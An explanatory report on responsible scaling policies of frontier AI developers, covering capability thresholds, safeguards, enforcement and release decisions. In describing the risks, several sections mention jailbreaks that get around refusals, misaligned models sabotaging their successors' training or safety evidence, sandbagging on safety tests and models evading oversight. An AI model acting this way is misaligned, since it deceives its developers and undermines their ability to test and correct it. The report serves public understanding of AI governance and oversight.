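# Responsible scaling policies: what AI developers promise, who enforces it and how it relates to public law

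## What is a responsible scaling policy?

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will keep its most capable models from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, the safeguards it must have ready once a model shows them, and the people who decide whether to go ahead with building or releasing the model. "Scaling" means making models more capable, whether through larger training runs or better tools and methods around the models. Most companies that write such policies are frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable of the day.

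Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Here, "scaling policy" refers to all of them and "RSP" only to Anthropic's. No law required these documents when the companies first wrote them. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since written part of their content into law, so it now matters which promises bind a company and to whom.

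### Why developers test for dangerous abilities

A large language model acquires its abilities by training on enormous amounts of text, rather than being programmed with them one by one. Its developer learns what it can do largely by trying it out. Some abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, the knowledge of biology that helps a medical researcher could also help somebody who wants to start an epidemic.

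Holden Karnofsky, who helped the nonprofit METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, works through this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who can use the model. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove the refusals altogether. Good protection against both is expensive, and unnecessary for a model that offers no more help than a textbook, so developers test their models to find out which ones need it.

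The ideal test would be an experiment in which one group of novices tried to build the weapon with basic equipment, a search engine and the model, while another group tried with the same resources but no model. No developer can run that experiment. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks with a harmless organism to simple questions about biology and chemistry, and most tests in 2024 were of the simple kind. Because these tests are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

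Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can neither argue that the risk is low nor show that it is high. It had already switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The evidence on computer security is much clearer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly all the major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance.

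### If-then commitments

In a scaling policy, the developer ties the test result to a consequence. This is usually called an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will delay release, or even further development, until safeguard Y is in place.

Karnofsky's biological example shows how much a developer has to specify. The "if" might be that a model can coach someone with a college education but no special training, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, until that person has a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Such a level of ability is called a capability threshold. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this kind of help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Until it can meet both conditions,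 it should not release the model or even keep it. Because the tests are rough, developers can also leave a margin and act when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold.

Responsible scaling policies appeal partly because people who disagree about the dangers of AI can accept the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think the danger is remote expect the company to pay for some tests and do little else. The policies do not suit harm that builds up through many small incidents, because it has no obvious threshold. Karnofsky concedes that people may do better to watch for such harm and react to it.

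### From one company to twelve

Anthropic (2023) announced the first RSP on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published the general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), on 26 September. The two organisations had worked together, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach.

Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. AI Safety Level 1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, level 2 for the chatbots of the time, and level 3 for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. The company put off defining the higher levels. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would have to pause the training of more powerful ones. METR wrote more general guidance for any developer. It thought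 a good policy should state which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protection the developer needs, how the developer will catch early signs of danger and whether it is prepared to pause. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was keeping its commitments.

OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", on 18 December. The company would release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests to alert the company before a model reached one. This first version was looser than the other two policies because Google DeepMind would decide case by case which safeguards each level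 required.

Anthropic has since taken some credit for these imitations, which it dates to "within a few months" of its own policy. Google DeepMind's policy came eight months after Anthropic's and had another influence. The British government had been urging companies since before its AI summit of November 2023 to adopt what it called responsible capability scaling, and Dragan and her co-authors use that phrase for the approach they were following. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, welcomed the campaign and said that the company wanted all frontier developers to have such a policy.

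Governments then turned the practice into a collective pledge. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), any company without a safety framework would publish one by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. In the extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge was voluntary, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed it, said in the same announcement that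 regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, had three detailed policies to compare. The December 2025 edition lists twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), points out that eight signatories had still not met their commitment some ten months after the deadline. Of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

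Twelve is a generous count, because only nine of the documents contain capability thresholds. Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's do not, so they lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

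A more recent review by the Future of Life Institute covered nine companies, with evidence up to early June 2026. It found published frameworks at five, all of which were already among METR's twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, and the reviewers urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Zhipu and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments.

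### What the authors hoped for

In 2024, Karnofsky gave two main purposes for these policies. The first was to help companies plan. A company that expects a model with a dangerous ability in a few years, and has said publicly what it will need by then, has a reason to start hiring security staff now. The second was to prepare for regulation. Companies would learn by trial which tests and safeguards were practical, and regulators could later make the proven ones compulsory. METR had expressed the same hope a year earlier. Some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering voluntary policies in place of regulation, and a month after publication it revised its page to say that it did not intend this. Anthropic also counted on rivals trying to match each other's safeguards in a "race to the top".

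Karnofsky roughly expected a year or two of voluntary policies to lead to industry standards and outside audits, and thought regulation might follow from about 2026. Legislators acted sooner. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But legislators copied the form of the voluntary policies more than any particular safeguard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had stalled while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Karnofsky had wanted governments eventually to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. The voluntary policies probably made legislation easier to pass, but they may also have limited how much legislators were willing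 to require.

Karnofsky and METR both originally suggested an escape clause from the commitment to pause, because they worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. In METR's version, a developer could carry on if it judged the danger from other companies' models unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities outright that its own scaling was no longer safe. With or without such a clause, the value of a company's promise depends on who can hold the company to it. The issue became pressing when Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause.

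### Four senses of "binding"

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is over the biological threshold but releases it without the filters its policy calls for. The promise it broke may have been binding in one or more of four senses.

A responsible scaling policy certainly binds its developer by reputation. Anyone can complain of a breach, including journalists, rival companies and research groups such as METR. Their complaints can attract publicity, which may lead the developer to explain itself or change course, and customers and employees may leave. But they cannot compel the developer to do anything, and they first have to find out about the breach. The response to the Seoul commitments gives some idea of how strong this pressure is. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by the end of 2025, though several of the policies were thin, and the other eight had published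 none and faced no visible consequences.

A company's internal rules may also make the promise binding. Anthropic's board approved the first RSP, and any change to it needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with a role in the company's governance. Under rules like these, the people who can complain are insiders, such as employees, safety officers, directors and trustees. If the rules give them enough power, they can have a release stopped or the responsible manager removed, which journalists cannot do. But the public has no standing, and the board can usually amend the rules it enforces.

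Contract and general law allow some parties to take the developer to court. A customer whose contract includes the policy could sue for breach and seek damages or release from the contract. A consumer-protection authority could treat the published promise as a deceptive statement and seek an order against the company, and investors who relied on it might claim their losses. People injured by the weapon could sue for compensation and cite the policy as evidence of the precautions the developer thought necessary. Each of these claimants needs something besides the broken promise, such as a contract term, a misled buyer or an injury. The Future of Life Institute reports that families have already brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Those cases concern injuries to individual users and would be much the same without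 scaling policies.

An AI statute can let a public authority obtain a penalty for a broken promise even if no one has been harmed. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for violations of SB 53, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Enforcement also depends on which document the statute covers. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so an attorney general may be unable to use such a law to enforce a promise that Anthropic makes only in its RSP.

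## What do the policies promise?

Developers often change their scaling policies, so anyone who wants to hold them to one has to start from the current wording. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. Both versions seem to have still been current in late November 2026, since *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a critique of the main frameworks that cites an OpenAI post of 18 November, uses them.

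Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. It is the newest of the four versions listed on the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Meta has changed the title of its policy as well as the text. It announced version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Singhal dates version 2.1 to October and gives its title as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The details of Meta's policy below come from version 2.

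### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

The core of the RSP is a table that describes four capability thresholds, summarises what Anthropic plans to do at each, and gives its recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its competitors do. It won't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't, since less careful companies could then pull ahead.

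Under most of the recommendations, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Earlier RSPs listed the controls that Anthropic needed at each level, but the company now thinks such lists are too rigid for models that don't exist yet.

A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Anthropic already treats its most powerful models as having crossed this threshold, and promises to maintain or improve their "ASL-3 protections", named after AI Safety Level 3 in the earlier RSPs. These include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report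 jailbreaks, and extra security around the weights. The industry recommendation is that individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

The next threshold is for new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the expertise currently needed to develop one. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it instead of recruiting such a specialist. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It also recommends that the industry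 reach roughly "SL4", though its own plan doesn't promise this. SL4 is the fourth of five levels on the think tank RAND's scale for the security of model weights, and at that level even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to steal the model.

The third threshold concerns misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developer did not intend. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The company promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that developers be able to make a strong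 case that such sabotage will not happen, supported by code review, restricted access and monitoring.

The highest threshold is for models that automate research. It could apply to fields such as energy or weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. The company would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost of employing them. It would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and seemed likely to accelerate further, and if the plausible cause was automation rather than extra staff or computing power.

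Doubling the speed of progress is harder than it sounds, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their effective resources grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the speed has doubled only if developers achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays constant. A company could therefore automate much of its research without crossing the threshold.

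Anthropic's list of its own commitments is longest at this threshold. The company says it will log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for tampering. It also says it will finish research projects on extreme security, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better than outsiders at breaking its own safeguards. It will publish Risk Reports on all this and have at least one independent expert review them. The recommendations are more demanding, since under them a developer should be able to argue that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and the developer's internal controls should restrain everyone, including the chief executive.

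### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy addresses "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI most closely watches three "Tracked Categories" of ability. To qualify, a category needs a plausible route to severe harm and tests that can measure the ability. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. In each category, a model rated High makes existing dangers significantly worse, while one rated Critical could create an unprecedented danger.

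| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help once connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
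| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model rated High, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse before it releases the model. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the security controls. A High rating for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which must be in place before OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally.

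At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient, and promises to "halt further development" until it has. This is the plainest promise to stop that any of the four companies makes. But OpenAI also expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches the Critical level, and if that update specifies sufficient safeguards, the halt will never apply.

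OpenAI has five further "Research Categories" for dangers that it cannot yet measure well or that matter mainly because they weaken other safeguards. They are long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging" (performing differently in safety tests than in real use). These categories carry milder consequences. For example, if OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it will find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

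### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has five Critical Capability Levels, three of them for misuse. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low or medium resources to cause additional severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a similar level for cyberattacks, and the third is an "exploratory" level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The other two levels concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the higher one when it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

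Once a model reaches any of these levels, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its planned use. It releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. At the research levels, risky uses inside the company need the same approval. Google DeepMind can continue developing a model without a safety case, but it must judge the security of the weights adequate. It recommends a security level for each threshold, based on RAND's scale: a reinforced level 2 for misuse, level 3 for accelerated research and level 4 for full automation.

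In April 2026 Google DeepMind added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. One is for help with weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. The other is for models with enough situational awareness and stealth to get around basic oversight. The company will periodically assess the risk from such models, including from its own use of them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the lower thresholds among the main improvements, but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

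Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, which fall into three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It then describes how AI could help cause each one. In one scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. In another, a model behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, so the company can no longer judge its safety before release.

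Meta rates each model by how much it could contribute to such scenarios without any safeguards. It can release a model rated "moderate or lower" without specific protection against these catastrophes. A model whose release could substantially contribute to any scenario is rated High, and Meta will release it only once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.

A Critical rating applies if development alone could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if release would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot prevent this in the planned form of release. Meta will continue developing such a model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase that Singhal also quotes from version 2.1. Oddly, Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but does not attach this limit to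 the High level.

### How firm are the words?

The firmest promises begin with "we will" or an equivalent. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to post any new version of the RSP no later than the day it takes effect. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept these promises by looking at the dates.

The central promises about safety are much harder to test. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind will not release a model above a threshold until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Each company decides whether it has met its own standard. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Singhal similarly objects that in all four companies'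 frameworks the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Both are right about who decides, but a company would still break its word, on any reading of "sufficient", if it skipped its tests or released a model after finding its safeguards insufficient.

Other firm promises can be met in either of two ways. Once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it will either maintain them as described or report noteworthy departures, usually in a later Risk Report. It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking this promise, as long as it reports the change. Beyond that, it says only that it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

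Anthropic makes weaker promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates. The RSP requires Anthropic to maintain the list and report its progress, but Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments". As of 19 October 2026, it had five dated goals. For instance, it wants AI to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement by January 2027. By July 2027, it wants to have made "a strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list of security measures.

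Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive includes a completed goal that shows how the grading works. In February 2026 the company set out to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It then built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the program against each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It published enough detail for readers to see what it had measured, but it designed, ran and marked the test itself.

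Anthropic changed two other goals. It moved the deadline for a study of extreme security measures from May to September so that it could work on more immediate security improvements. In October it retired a goal on alignment, having tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. The company had promised only to "strive to avoid" making goals easier simply because it could not meet them, so neither decision broke a firm promise. It published both changes and its reasons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, values the Roadmap and Risk Reports for this transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

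Some of the RSP's "we will" promises are also weaker than they look because of the Roadmap. In the row on automated research, Anthropic says that it will complete its security projects and systematically assess its models' alignment. But according to a footnote, the column containing these promises only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and many of them come from the Roadmap, where they are goals. After Anthropic retired the alignment goal, the corresponding "we will" remained in the RSP.

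Expectations are weaker still. Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk once AI can automate research. It thinks AI could do this as soon as early 2027, and expects to have accomplished most of its Roadmap goals by then. If it is wrong, critics could hardly accuse it of breaking a promise, because it only made a forecast.

The recommendations don't bind anyone, including the companies that make them. They include the right-hand column of Anthropic's table and Google DeepMind's security levels. Google DeepMind recommends the levels it thinks the whole field should adopt, but it can settle for less if it judges its existing security adequate. SL4, the most demanding security standard either company names, is therefore only a recommendation in both policies.

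### Promises that depend on competitors

To decide whether a model crosses a misuse threshold, developers measure its danger against a world with less AI, so competitors' models generally don't affect the result. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline for new weapons. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Meta uses much the same baseline in its main cyberattack scenarios. Competitors matter next, when the company decides what to do about the danger.

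Anthropic makes commitments for three situations in Appendix A of the RSP. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those over the automated-research threshold.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and release as long as necessary. The commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
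- **All relevant competitors are careful.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** It reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's version, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. The company will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything. This commitment does not depend on how capable the models are.

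None of these commitments covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is also the one that worries it most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. Uncertainty about competitors also leaves it with no obligation to delay, since both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

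If Anthropic goes ahead in such a race, it can argue from marginal risk, the danger that its models add to what other companies' models already pose. When it relies partly on this argument and thinks the danger from the industry as a whole is high, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to promote regulation. It also has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. The clause requires these disclosures but no minimum level of safeguards.

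OpenAI does set a minimum in its equivalent clause. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are. OpenAI may be able to avoid these demanding conditions, because its internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. A careless competitor could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI using the clause.

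Google DeepMind builds the comparison into its normal procedure. When it assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider that another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, so that its own release would add little danger. It may also accept weaker security for its weights if other companies protect similar models at the same level. It does not have to announce that it has done so, or keep its protections stronger than the other company's. Two developers with this rule could each justify weak security by pointing to the other's. Google DeepMind does not list competitors' models among the factors for releasing a model above its research thresholds, although the comparison on security applies there too.

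Meta compares each new model with similar ones, including those from other companies, and uses information about them when it estimates the remaining risk. Because its definition of Critical includes the word "uniquely", Meta could also argue that a model is not Critical if a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible. But the model would still be High, and need safeguards before release, if releasing it could contribute substantially to the catastrophe.

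### What the policies leave out

All four companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and all cover automated AI research in some form. Their coverage of other risks varies.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research only | Threshold | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
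| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Threshold | Research only | Lower, "tracked" threshold | Threshold |

Some of the gaps are deliberate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the harm did not fit its criteria, and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still forbids customers to use its products for political manipulation. It moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get, so it cannot study the danger fully on its own. OpenAI and Meta both exclude gradual harm that people could still repair. Meta says it deals with such harm through other safety processes. Meta is the only one of the four to list massive fraud among its catastrophes, under cybersecurity.

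The RSP's lack of a cyberattack threshold is harder to understand. Anthropic's Mythos model has a record of finding and exploiting software flaws that would make it at least High, and perhaps Critical, under OpenAI's definitions. Anthropic has other ways to deal with the danger, including its usage policy and the Roadmap goal on investigating attacks. It must also explain in each Risk Report how it chose which threats to assess, so it could include cyberattack there without adding a threshold. But the RSP does not specify what safeguards a model with Mythos's hacking skills must have before Anthropic releases it.

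## How does a company decide whether to release a model?

Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it, writes up the risks and gets approval. OpenAI goes through its whole procedure for each new frontier model it plans to release, and again if it changes a model enough to make the old paperwork out of date, for instance by letting customers retrain it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but prepares its main assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months for all its important models together.

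### From threat model to test results

Developers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause a catastrophe, how they might do it and where an AI model could help. OpenAI divides creating a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Specialists write test questions about each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

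Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best available software for using tools and handling long tasks. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Testers also make mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities.

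OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The tests are only proxies, so if the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", in which specialists might try to misuse the model or run a study in a real laboratory.

### When a company cannot rule the danger out

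OpenAI's staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a more in-depth investigation. The group isn't bound by the scores, since it also considers other evidence and how reliable the tests are.

Anthropic once tried to make this step more mechanical. Under its first RSP, it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and dangerous ones, so that tests would give early warning. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The new policy required a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release a model without stronger safeguards.

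Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not concluded that the model was over the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial described in the model's system card, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older ASL-2 protections, after people using that model had scored 42 percent.

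A good written plan is still far from a working weapon, and the trial was too small to measure the difference precisely. Anthropic could reasonably have found the same scores reassuring. It chose the stricter interpretation when doing so mainly meant more filtering and tighter security, and it could still release the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, also because it was uncertain whether its model was dangerous. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and for the first time treated a model as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

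### Checking the safeguards

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, its staff list the plausible ways someone could use it to cause severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well these work, and the result they require. For example, they might measure how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without being caught. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, but now considers that approach flawed. A model that refuses a standard test question may still answer an attacker who rephrases it.

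The staff then write a Safeguards Report, which covers the remaining risk and any known weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier models, so for a typical release the advisory group mostly has to decide whether the old safeguards still suit the new model.

Anthropic planned its ASL-3 safeguards in layers, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. Access controls and classifiers come first. Slower monitoring is then meant to flag suspicious conversations after they happen, perhaps using a cheap model that passes doubtful cases to a better one. The last layer is a rapid-response procedure for dealing with any jailbreaks that are discovered.

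A company can rely on such a design only if it knows whether each layer is working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although only to "low". Anthropic had approved releases during those months while relying on a safeguard that did not fully work.

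### Who writes the assessment, and who approves it?

Anthropic's own specialists draft the Risk Report. For each threat, they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether they think the company has crossed the relevant threshold. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The RSP sets no numerical limit on either, so weighing them is a matter of judgement.

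The 186-page report published on 14 August 2026 covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. That is 30 days before publication, the longest gap the RSP allows. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, which can be in the system card.

Before approval, colleagues check the report for weak arguments and missing evidence. Anthropic tried this with a report on Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk, before its policy required such a report. It published that report with criticism from its Alignment Stress-Testing team and a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). Under the current RSP, the people who approve a report receive the internal comments, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish them.

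The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The RSP has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The RSO also approves relevant decisions about individual models, so the company can release a model without waiting for the next Risk Report.

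The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, along with the report and the internal comments, only after the two executives have approved it. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve it themselves. This is a sensible safeguard, since a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that its competitors are just as dangerous. However, the RSO interprets the policy, and so is presumably the first to decide whether marginal risk plays a major role.

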